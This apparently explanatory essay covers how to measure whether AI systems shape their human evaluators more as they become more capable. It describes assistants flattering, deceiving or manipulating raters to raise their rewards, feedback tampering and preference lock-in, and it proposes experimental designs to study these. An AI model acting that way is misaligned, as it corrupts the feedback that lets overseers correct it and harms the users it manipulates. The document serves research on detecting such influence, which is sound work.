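# How to measure whether AI systems shape their evaluators more as they become more capable

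## What evaluator shaping is, and the two views of where it is heading

Evaluator shaping occurs when an AI system changes its evaluator in a way that favours the system's later scores. An evaluator is anyone or anything whose judgement developers use to train a system or to choose between systems, such as a paid rater, a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, or a second model that marks outputs. The system may change the evaluator's beliefs, tastes or standards for a good answer. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, where theorists asked what happens when a system can affect the source of its own reward. Chat assistants have made this a practical matter, because developers train them partly on human approval and some of the people who judge them talk to them every day.

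Two competing views of where evaluator shaping is heading start from the same facts about training. According to the amplification thesis, evaluator shaping grows as systems become more capable, and it grows faster than people can correct it. According to the small-and-checked view, it is small, grows little with capability, and stays small because users, developers, competitors and regulators restrain it.

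### How an assistant learns from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that this gives the model impressive abilities but does not by itself direct them toward what people want. Developers address this in the next stage, post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same request, and developers combine the rankings if more than one person judged the answers. Developers then use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer they have not seen. Finally, they adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

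*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual mathematical form, the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives every answer a number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's number is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Developers choose the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

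Ordinary users can take the place of paid raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight hearts had relative to helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with none, and the version with a heavy weight received 28% more. The most visible difference was a more positive, bubbly tone. Over-optimization also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly.

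Neither procedure records why a rating was high. Training reinforces whatever behavior came before the high rating, whether that was sound advice, a low-effort goodbye, a wrong answer that looked right, or something that changed the grader's standards.

But a frozen reward model stays the same for the whole training run, however the assistant behaves. Influencing people can still increase the assistant's reward in two ways. First, an answer can affect the rater's state of mind when she judges it. Second, when developers collect new ratings during training or for each new release, people who have spent months using the old version rate the next one. The second way isn't possible if a developer trains once on an old set of ratings and never collects more.

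### What counts as evaluator shaping

The nearest older term is "feedback tampering". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it for an agent that influences how its reward function is trained or updated, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. "Tampering" suggests a plan, but evaluator shaping requires only that the system caused a change in its evaluators and that the change favours its scores. Because people also change their minds for other reasons, the system counts as the cause only of change beyond what would have happened anyway.

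A hypothetical user, Dana, keeps quarrelling with her partner and asks an assistant most evenings what to do. She rates many of the replies, and the developer uses her ratings to train the next version. In January she gives a thumbs up to a reply that asks how the last quarrel looked from her partner's side. All spring the assistant takes her side, warmly and at length. By June she marks the January reply down as unsupportive and gives high ratings to replies that agree with her. This is evaluator shaping if she would not have changed without the assistant and the next version scores better because she did.

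Now suppose Dana liked being agreed with from the start. The assistant agrees with her, and she rewards it. This is sycophancy, agreement that neither the facts nor her interests warrant. It may harm her, but it doesn't change how she grades. Given the same two replies in January and June, she would choose the same one. The sign-offs at Meta look like a similar case, in which the model learned through training to exploit a taste users already had.

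Deception can also raise a score without changing the grader's standards. The assistant might invent a study showing that most couples who separate for a month reconcile. Dana has always wanted accurate advice, believes she has received it, and rates the reply highly. If she learned that the study does not exist, she would rate it much lower. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a wrong answer may get a high rating because it looks convincing, and that the danger grows where the model knows more than its raters. Deception and shaping are a little hard to separate, because a deceived person does hold a new belief. It seems best to count an effect as shaping only if it outlasts the answer. If the reply convinces Dana that the assistant knows the research, and she stops checking its claims, the deception has become shaping because it raises her later ratings too.

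Finally, Dana's brother asks the same assistant about his own marriage, on an account whose conversations the developer never uses, and it persuades him to leave his wife. This may be the most serious of these cases in human terms, but he is not an evaluator. His change of mind never reaches a reward model, so training cannot reinforce whatever produced it. Participants in typical persuasion experiments are in the same position, which limits what those experiments can show about graders.

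### The amplification thesis

The thesis is a composite. Its premises come from different authors, none of whom argues for the whole chain in the works discussed below:

1. Training on feedback rewards influence over the grader.
2. More capable systems find and use such influence better.
3. Evaluators do not become harder to influence at the same pace.
4. Correction lags behind.

The claim that training rewards influence is mainly theoretical. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states it most precisely. The paper adds a variable for the person's cognitive state to the standard mathematical description of a decision problem. This state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluations, and the system's actions can change it. In the paper's example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy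 theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but once the system has converted him, he values each further exposure at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step onwards. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment therefore does best by converting him.

They regard ordinary RLHF for language models as closer to an even more permissive case, in which only the person's final evaluation counts and Bob's first objection is ignored. This is because raters compare answers after reading them. They argue that, without special measures, training may lead a model to win the rater's choice by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

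Others make the same claim more plainly. In *REALab*, a DeepMind report on tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) hold that any feedback mechanism can be influenced. They imagine a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games because the user's new wants are easier to predict and therefore to satisfy. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that current training methods "may reward models for manipulating users". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data skews the reward and so causes a model's behaviour to drift.

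*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system may not act on an incentive to influence people: too little data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that settles on a worse solution. Larger models with more training should meet fewer of these obstacles, which gives some support to the premise that shaping increases with capability. The paper also argues that a system whose outputs hardly affect people gains nothing from changing them, whereas one that can change them easily often does. The incentive itself may therefore be missing in weak systems and appear in strong ones, so finding no increase across today's models would not guarantee that none appears later. Longer planning also gives systems more opportunity to influence people, since a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step. Kumar and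 colleagues likewise expected more ways of influencing feedback to become available as systems get better at understanding and shaping their surroundings.

Bengio and colleagues cite a relevant experiment on 17 models, in which each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.8 percentage points more persuasion. The experiment measured how far models moved people when researchers set them to persuade (their efficacy). It did not measure how often they would do so unasked (their propensity), and the participants were not grading anything for training. The slope is also shallow enough that a defender of the small-and-checked view could cite it as support.

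The premise that evaluators fail to keep up has the weakest support of the four. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling text as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and that people who know AI well or use it often fall for deception just as often as others. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a contrasting result. In two preregistered experiments with 3,208 participants, AI-literacy warnings cut political persuasion by 48% (interval 37 to 60%). This is a large effect for a small intervention, and it is evidence that evaluators can become more resistant. It does not refute the premise, because the remaining effect could grow with the next generation of models unless warnings also improve, and neither source compares how fast models and warnings improve.

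Some evaluators are themselves models, and a literacy warning does not help them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that model judges are taking over a growing share of preference collection, so a bias may pass from model to model with no human rater in between.

The argument that correction lags rests on a difference between two kinds of fault. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), developers can in principle stop a system from exploiting a flawed reward model by improving the model, but interference with the feedback that trains it may need another remedy. If Dana's standards have shifted, for example, a more accurate model of Dana reproduces the shift more accurately. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) adds that developers could monitor for tampering and penalise it, but that this "only scales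 to tampering we can detect", and asks how anyone would determine whether a system influences preferences. Routine checks may also miss such influence. *Rater State Bias* concerns raters under psychological strain, but the same problem applies here, because a test set drawn from the same affected raters cannot reveal what has happened to them.

Carroll and colleagues call the extreme case lock-in. Once Bob has been converted, he says he wants more conspiracy theories when asked again, so even regularly retraining the system on his current preferences may keep those preferences in place.

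### The small-and-checked view

On this view, which is also a composite, people are hard to influence, any effects fade, developers lose users when manipulation is visible, and post-training removes whatever manipulation remains.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue most directly that people are hard to persuade. Their paper on generative AI and elections, *Don't Panic Yet*, aims to acknowledge the effects of AI while recognising the social and political conditions that constrain it. Their summary at the Oxford Internet Institute calls mass persuasion "inherently challenging" whatever the tools. They draw on an older dispute, which the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes as between those who think people are credulous and open to simple psychological tricks and those who think people are shrewd. The review cites Hugo Mercier for the second position,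 along with work by Alexander Coppock and by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that finds small effects from political campaigns and advertising.

Much of this may not carry over to evaluators. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why influence outside the laboratory may stay limited: distributing a message costs more than writing it, rival views compete with it, and being wrong has consequences. But Dana opens the assistant herself every evening, hears no rival views in the chat window, and faces no consequences for a misjudged thumbs up. According to the same review, those who argue that people are hard to fool hold that lapses of judgement occur mostly where a belief has little concrete effect on one's life. Their theory is less reassuring than it first appears, because it seems to predict that Dana will resist influence when deciding whether to leave her partner but give way when rating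 a reply, which has little effect on her life. In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon dismisses the fear that AI will soon swing elections but warns of a steady erosion of trust in institutions.

Experiments provide good evidence that persuasive effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effects of both AI and human persuaders shrank substantially within months, and an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. However, Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. Even an effect that fades matters more for someone who talks to an AI every evening and grades it on the spot than for someone persuaded once. *AI out-persuades expert humans* leaves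 open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it.

Carroll and colleagues, who do not hold this view, explain how shaping could lose users. Clickbait raises engagement today but wears down trust afterwards, so a system trained over a longer horizon does better without it. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Developers also react to complaints, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. But complaints catch only influence that people notice and dislike. In the Meta data, a heart share 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, though this is only a correlation. Users whose standards have drifted towards what the assistant offers are likely to be satisfied customers, so competition does less to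 discourage shaping when the shaping has succeeded.

Confidence that post-training can handle the problem comes most clearly from Han and colleagues, who say they address the exploitation of their reward model by balancing it against helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness scores fell only slightly when they gave the reward model a moderate weight and fell further when they gave it a heavy one, while safety scores dropped by similar amounts in both cases. Developers also commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its state before reinforcement learning, which suppresses meaningless outputs that score well. These methods can remedy faults visible in the text, but not faults in the reader's judgment. The Meta test could have looked for such faults because it assigned users to the bubbly version at random. The team could have shown all three groups the same replies afterwards and compared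 their grades, but the paper reports the hearts users gave, not this comparison.

Bengio and colleagues write that risks from manipulation could rise sharply through training and dependence or level off because of real-world complications, and they don't commit to either view.

### When a change of preference is legitimate

Suppose instead that the assistant had taught Dana to tell an argument about housework from a pattern of contempt, and she had come to value replies that ask about both sides. The grades she gave would have changed, perhaps as much as in the bad case, and a version of the assistant that was good at such replies would have scored higher as a result. Under the definition, this is also evaluator shaping, but it is a kind of learning that few people would want to prevent.

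A rule against all influence would therefore be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, reject treating any significant change from a person's initial state as harm, because people change without being manipulated and a news service is supposed to update its readers' beliefs. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and deny that there is an untouched set of preferences to protect. Preferences form partly through interaction, with tools and media as much as with people, and schools and public-health programmes shape them openly. Kanwal and Tran ask that preferences change along a coherent path that the person endorses on reflection and that rests on good grounds for belief, with bounds against manipulation.

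Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, consider how a preference came about. People have preferences about that process, and on the account they draw on, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable ways for preferences to change, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a system that changed his taste would benefit him. They conclude that causal analysis alone is not enough to separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

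They also acknowledge that a system might change the higher-order preferences first, which would weaken their proposal. This problem is serious for evaluators, because if researchers ask Dana in June whether she approves of her June standards, they are relying on the same judgement that is in doubt.

Carroll and colleagues give a formal reason why measuring the size of an influence can't show whether it is acceptable. Suppose the conspiracy theories in the Bob example were replaced with, say, a demanding course of study that he dreads until he has begun it. The first step would still lose 100 and each later step would still gain 100, but the influence would now look kind. Since the mathematical structure is the same in both cases, it can't determine whether the influence is acceptable. They also test a strict criterion, which allows influence only if every version of the person, before and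 after, finds the result at least as good as having no system at all. In some of their examples, including the conspiracy case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

An experiment on Dana could thus measure how far her grades moved and how much of that movement the assistant caused, yet produce the same figures for the flattery and the lesson. To tell the two apart, researchers would also need to know whether the reasons she now gives are true, whether she could see the influence while it was happening, and whether she would have agreed to the change in January if she had been told how it would come about.

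## The quantity to measure: how the induced shift changes with capability

Suppose that researchers recruit a few hundred people in Dana's position and show each of them two fixed replies to a complaint about a partner. One reply takes the writer's side, and the other asks how the quarrel looked to the partner. Everyone grades both replies out of 100 in January and again in June, and in between a randomly chosen half of them use the assistant. The researchers track the flattering reply's lead over the balanced one. To invent some figures, the lead grows from 10 points to 22 among the people with the assistant. Among the people without it the lead also grows, from 10 to 15, perhaps because a popular podcast spent the spring telling listeners to stand up for themselves. The assistant is responsible only for the growth beyond that:

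induced shift = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

= (22 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 7 points

The subtraction works because the assistant was assigned at random. If people had chosen for themselves, those who already wanted more agreement might have been the ones to sign up, and we would mistake their existing trend for an effect of the assistant.

The idea comes from work on recommender systems, the algorithms that pick videos or news items for a user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the preferences that people develop under a given recommender with a "natural" drift, approximated by a recommender that shows items at random. All the users were simulated, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Under random recommendations, the users' preferences drifted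 away from where the trained recommenders pushed them, so a before-and-after comparison would have understated the push. The items that users chose under the recommender trained for long-term engagement were worth 7.49 by the preferences they ended up with, which on its own would make the system look successful. The same items were worth −1.09 by the preferences those users would have had under random recommendations.

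The induced shift depends on what the experimenter chooses "without it" to mean. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the control group had no persuasive conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the control group got information cards that also favoured one side, so the estimate is closer to what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. For Dana, the realistic alternative might be a rival company's assistant. But if the rival flatters just as much, the measured shift will be zero even though both companies' evaluators drift in the same direction. A control group without any assistant avoids this problem but is harder to maintain.

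### Anchor items

The two fixed replies are anchor items, which are texts or pairs of answers that people grade again at intervals. Because the text stays the same, a change in its average grade must come from the graders. Ordinary ratings can't isolate a change in the graders. If the share of replies that get a thumbs up rises from 60% to 70% over the spring, the assistant may have improved or its users may have become easier to please.

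School examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. They can do this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its index of model capability uses the same approach. An anchor item instead checks the examiner, by keeping the exam script fixed and seeing whether the examiner still gives it the same mark.

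Grading can change a person's criteria even without any influence from an AI system. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, a study of how 60 language models respond to insistent users, Parikh (2026) cites work by Shreya Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people revise their criteria as they grade. Parikh dealt with it by letting the scoring rules change once and then freezing them. Researchers can't freeze a person's criteria, but they can have the control group grade the same anchors on the same dates. Subtracting the control group's shift then removes the effect of grading itself.

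Only shifts in the system's favour matter here, so each anchor pair should set an answer in the system's own style against an equally sound answer in another style. The researchers should fix the pairs before anyone starts using the assistant, and people shouldn't know which system wrote which answer. If Dana remembers giving the balanced reply 80 in January, she may give it 80 again in June to be consistent, which would hide a real change. Showing each person a random selection from a large pool of pairs each time reduces this problem and keeps the group averages comparable. Pairs that include the style of a competitor's assistant could show whether people had moved towards this system or towards chatbots in general.

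### Why the slope alone does not test the amplification thesis

The amplification thesis concerns growth, so the next step is to compare induced shifts across models. The capability slope is the change in the induced shift for a given rise in capability. If one model shifts its users' grades by 4 points and another, trained with 100 times the compute, shifts them by 7, the slope is 3 points over two tenfold increases in compute, or 1.5 points per tenfold increase. On a capability index where the two models are 20 points apart, the same difference gives a slope of 0.15 grade points per index point. With many models, researchers fit a line. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each model's effect against the control group and regressed those estimates on the logarithm of compute. They also tried a flexible curve, which didn't predict significantly better than the straight line. That check is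 worth repeating in any study of evaluators, because Carroll and colleagues argue that weak systems may have no incentive to influence people until they are able to, which suggests a bend somewhere in the line.

The amplification thesis predicts a positive slope, but so do several more ordinary explanations. A more capable model knows more and explains things more clearly, so people may come to prefer its manner even if the developer never trained it on anyone's approval. The thesis is distinctive in its premise that training on feedback rewards influence over the grader. To test that premise, researchers need to compare feedback-trained models with matched models that had no such training, at two or more levels of capability, and check whether the slope is steeper for the feedback-trained models.

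The table gives invented induced shifts, in points, for two possible worlds. The feedback-trained models behave identically in both.

| | Smaller base model | Larger base model (10 times the compute) | Slope per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-trained, in both worlds | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| No feedback training, world A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| No feedback training, world B | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A team that tests only feedback-trained models finds a slope of 3 in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in. The worlds differ in the extra slope, which is (6 − 3) minus the same difference for models without feedback training. This is 3 − 3 = 0 in world A and 3 − 0 = 3 in world B. World A may still be worrying, because evaluators there also shift more with each generation. But feedback training doesn't cause that growth in world A, so a developer who stopped using ratings would not stop it.

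If all four groups share one control group, the control group's drift cancels out of the extra slope. Measuring the size of each shift still requires the control group, and the small-and-checked view concerns size as well as growth.

Matching the models is the hard part. The cleanest way is to start from the same two base models, teach all the copies to hold a conversation by imitating example dialogues, and then train half of the copies on human ratings. The example dialogues should not come from a feedback-trained assistant, or the comparison models may learn the behaviour being measured. Training on ratings also tends to make a model more pleasant and more competent in ways unrelated to influence, so the other copies should probably get an equal amount of extra training on tasks whose scores don't depend on raters, such as problems with checkable answers. The experiment with heart emoji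 at Meta nearly supplied one column of such a table, but it lacked anchor items and a second level of capability.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a shallower slope for models that companies had post-trained than for open models that the researchers had tuned uniformly on 100,000 conversations (a difference of −1.41 points per tenfold compute, interval −2.76 to −0.13). This is only weak evidence against the amplification thesis, because the companies' methods were secret and differed from the researchers' tuning in much more than the use of feedback, and because every model was instructed to persuade.

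The conclusion can also depend on the units used to measure the shift. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models, measures effects as odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. In an invented example, the share of people who switch to preferring the flattering reply rises from 2% to 4% for models without feedback training, and from 10% to 20% for feedback-trained models. The second rise is five times as large in percentage points, but the odds increase by similar factors, 2.0 and 2.3. Odds seem better for testing whether the same mechanism is at work in both kinds of model. Percentage points are better for estimating the damage to the training data, because the effect on the reward model depends on how many raters switch. Researchers should choose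 the units before they see the results.

### Scales of capability

"More capable" needs a number, and each of the usual numbers brings something else along with it.

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. The arithmetic is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. On that estimate, a model trained eight months later with the same hardware budget has twice the effective compute. Hackenburg and colleagues' list of models uses the term differently for open models, whose "effective compute" equals six times parameters times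 tokens, with no adjustment for algorithms. The adjustment may also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows for innovations that save proportionally more compute at large scale than at small scale, in which case a tenfold step in effective compute depends on the scale at which it is measured.

Companies also rarely publish these figures for their newest models. Hackenburg and colleagues had to use outside estimates for the closed models. For GPT-4.5, they relied on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times the compute of GPT-4.

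A bigger problem for this subject is that Ho and colleagues deliberately leave out post-training, where feedback comes in. Ranking models by training compute can therefore put them in the wrong order of capability. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. GPT-5 still scores well above GPT-4.5, at 2.65 against 2.09, on the benchmark scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

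That benchmark scale is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model of ratings, with a model facing a benchmark in place of two answers facing each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. By Epoch AI's figures, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which separates models less sharply. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the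 length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

The index requires no guesses about compute, and it takes in whatever post-training has added. It has its own confounds:

- Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures capability. Claude models did better than their scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images.
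- The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability. A model could climb the index through better coding and be no better at moving a reader.
- Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which inflates some models' scores.
- Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data, so a study should fix one edition in advance.

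*Frontier Lag* also considers Chatbot Arena as an alternative scale. That is reasonable for most purposes but would be a serious mistake here, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers, and those voters are evaluators. If a model has shifted people's standards in its own favour, its rank rises, so the capability scale would include the effect the researchers want to measure.

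Release date is easy to find, but it mixes capability with other things that change in newer models, such as training methods, product features and the lessons developers drew from past scandals. Among the 54 models in Parikh's data with both an ECI score and a release date, the two had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. More capable and newer models tended to give in to user pressure less often, with the rate of giving in correlating with capability at −0.64 and with date at −0.67. Once Parikh held either one constant, the other's correlation shrank to −0.23 or −0.10, and neither was statistically significant. So his panel can't show whether models give in less because they are more capable or because they are more recent.

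A more basic problem with slopes per index point is that a point may not represent the same difference in capability across the scale. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory 10 points mean as much at the bottom as at the top. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data may only rank models, since a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability or almost none. If so, "0.15 points of shift per index point" has no stable meaning. Järviniemi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by sorting models into four capability groups, mainly by METR's measure, and using the ECI as a check. Even so, they are less confident about trends across models than about effects within a single model.

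The two-by-two design also avoids much of this trouble. Both rows contain the same smaller and larger base model, so stretching or squeezing the capability scale between them changes both slopes by the same factor and can't change which is steeper. This holds only if researchers match on the base model. Feedback training can itself raise or lower benchmark scores, so if they match on ECI scores after post-training, they may compare a feedback-trained model with a larger one that never had that training.

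### What the total is made of

An induced shift measured over months is the joint result of several things that can change separately. As a rough accounting,

total shaping = propensity × efficacy × hours × (1 − share corrected)

Propensity here is a rate per hour of use, and efficacy is the effect of a single reply. The share corrected includes effects that fade, effects that users notice and recover from, and ratings that the developer discards or gives less weight before training.

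In an invented example, an older assistant produces one flattering reply per hour. Each such reply moves a user's grades by 0.1 points, people use the assistant for 10 hours a month, and half of the effect gets corrected. The total is 1 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 points a month. The assistant's successor flatters twice an hour and people use it for 20 hours a month, while efficacy stays at 0.1 points per reply and half of the effect still gets corrected. The total is now 2 × 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 2 points a month, four times as much. For the total to stay at 0.5, the share corrected would have to rise from a half to seven eighths. Influence "outruns correction" when this share rises too slowly to keep the total from growing, even if it rises with every release.

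The usual persuasion experiment holds both propensity and hours of use fixed, so its slope shows only how efficacy changes with capability. If feedback training mainly makes flattery more frequent, or makes the assistant pleasant enough that people stay longer, such an experiment could find no change with capability even as the total shift grew. The models in a two-by-two test should therefore behave as they normally would. It would be useful to run the test once with fixed hours and once with people free to use the assistant as much as they like, since the difference between the two results is the part of the shift due to time.

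Researchers also can't measure one factor and infer another from it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. More frequent cues did not consistently predict larger changes. The multiplication above is therefore only a way to keep track of the factors, and it doesn't imply that twice as much flattery always has twice the effect.

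Their measure of propensity also doesn't quite fit evaluator shaping. They gave the model a covert goal both when they told it to use particular manipulative cues and when they did not. An assistant talking to Dana has no such assigned goal. Its propensity comes from training, and researchers would have to count how often it uses such cues in ordinary conversations.

### How many people, and what a null result means

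For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference the researchers want to detect, divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, meaning that a true difference of zero would produce a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a true difference of size d would show up as significant four times in five.

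Suppose that individual changes in the flattering reply's lead have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a shift of 7 points (d = 0.35) then requires about 130 people per group, and detecting a shift of 2 points (d = 0.1) requires 1,570. Detecting the extra slope takes more people because its estimate combines the noise of four groups. An extra slope of 2 points over one tenfold step requires about 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or some 12,600 in all, four times the total for a simple difference of the same size.

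If people's January grades correlate at 0.7 with their June grades, adjusting for the January grades removes about half of the variance, so the study needs about half as many people as an analysis of June grades alone. But people drop out of long studies, so the starting group has to be larger than the formula gives. Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated scale differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the estimated gain from ten times the compute. With only one small and one large base model, a difference like that could be mistaken for an effect of capability, so several model families would have to show the same pattern.

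A finding of "no significant effect" can be weak evidence for the small-and-checked view. A study with 50 people per group would miss a 2-point shift nearly every time, so its failure to find one is almost no evidence that the shift is absent. Large studies can have the same problem. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the slope for company-trained models was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is compatible with no slope or with one as steep as that of the uniformly tuned models.

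To show that an effect is small, researchers can use an equivalence test. They state beforehand the largest effect they would consider negligible, say 1 point in either direction. Then they run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is reliably below +1 and reliably above −1. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. An estimate of 0.3 with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8 passes. An estimate of 0.3 with an interval from −1 to 1.6 fails, even though neither estimate differs significantly from zero. If the true effect is zero, a comparison of two groups needs about 17.1 / m² people per group for 80% power, where m is the margin in standard deviations. Showing that an effect is smaller than the margin therefore takes about as many people as detecting an effect the size of the margin.

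Choosing the margin requires a judgement about consequences, and one way to make it is to ask how large a shift would change which version of an assistant a developer releases. In the Bradley–Terry model, if two versions are evenly matched, a change of 0.04 in the difference between their scores raises one version's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. A developer who bases release decisions on differences that small can't treat the shift as negligible, while one who requires a clear win could set a much wider margin.

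### Weighing a result that falls between the views

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predicted a result. If the result was three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, it favours the first by 3 to 1, and someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the first a 75% probability. To use this method, both sides have to say what they expect before the study runs.

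Here is an invented example. Supporters of the amplification thesis predict an extra slope of 3 points per tenfold compute, and supporters of the small-and-checked view predict 0. Each side attaches a standard deviation of 1 to its prediction. The study then finds 1.6 with a standard error of 0.3. The prediction's uncertainty and the measurement's combine to a variance of 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, and with normal distributions the likelihood ratio is

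e^(((1.6 − 0)² − (1.6 − 3)²) / (2 × 1.09)) = e^(0.6 / 2.18) ≈ 1.3

So the result favours amplification by about 1.3 to 1, and someone who began at 50% should move to about 57%. If the study had found 3, the ratio would have been e^(9 / 2.18), or about 60 to 1. A result of 0 would have favoured the small-and-checked view by the same ratio.

The estimated extra slope of 1.6 is more than five standard errors from zero, so a true value of exactly zero is no longer believable. In that sense, feedback training does make evaluator shaping grow. But supporters of the small-and-checked view, as they stated it here, did not predict exactly zero, and 1.6 lies almost halfway between the two predictions.

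More participants would hardly help, because even with no measurement error, a result of 1.6 would favour amplification by only 1.35 to 1. Narrower predictions would make more difference. If each side had given a standard deviation of 0.5, the same result would favour amplification by about 2.4 to 1, but it would also be more than two standard deviations from both predictions, so it would be sensible to doubt them both.

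## Persuasion experiments across models of different size

Experiments on political persuasion come closest to measuring how AI systems' influence on people changes with capability. Researchers gave many language models the same instruction, to change a stranger's mind about a policy, and compared how far opinions moved. The results show how effectively models change policy opinions when instructed to, whereas the amplification thesis concerns standards for grading an assistant. However, the experiments included tens of thousands of people and models whose training compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000.

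### Written messages

In the first large experiment of this kind, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on 10 American policy issues. They recruited 25,982 adults in the United States. Some read a message by a model, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group gave its opinion without reading anything. The team fine-tuned every open base model on the same general instruction data, so that size was the main difference between them.

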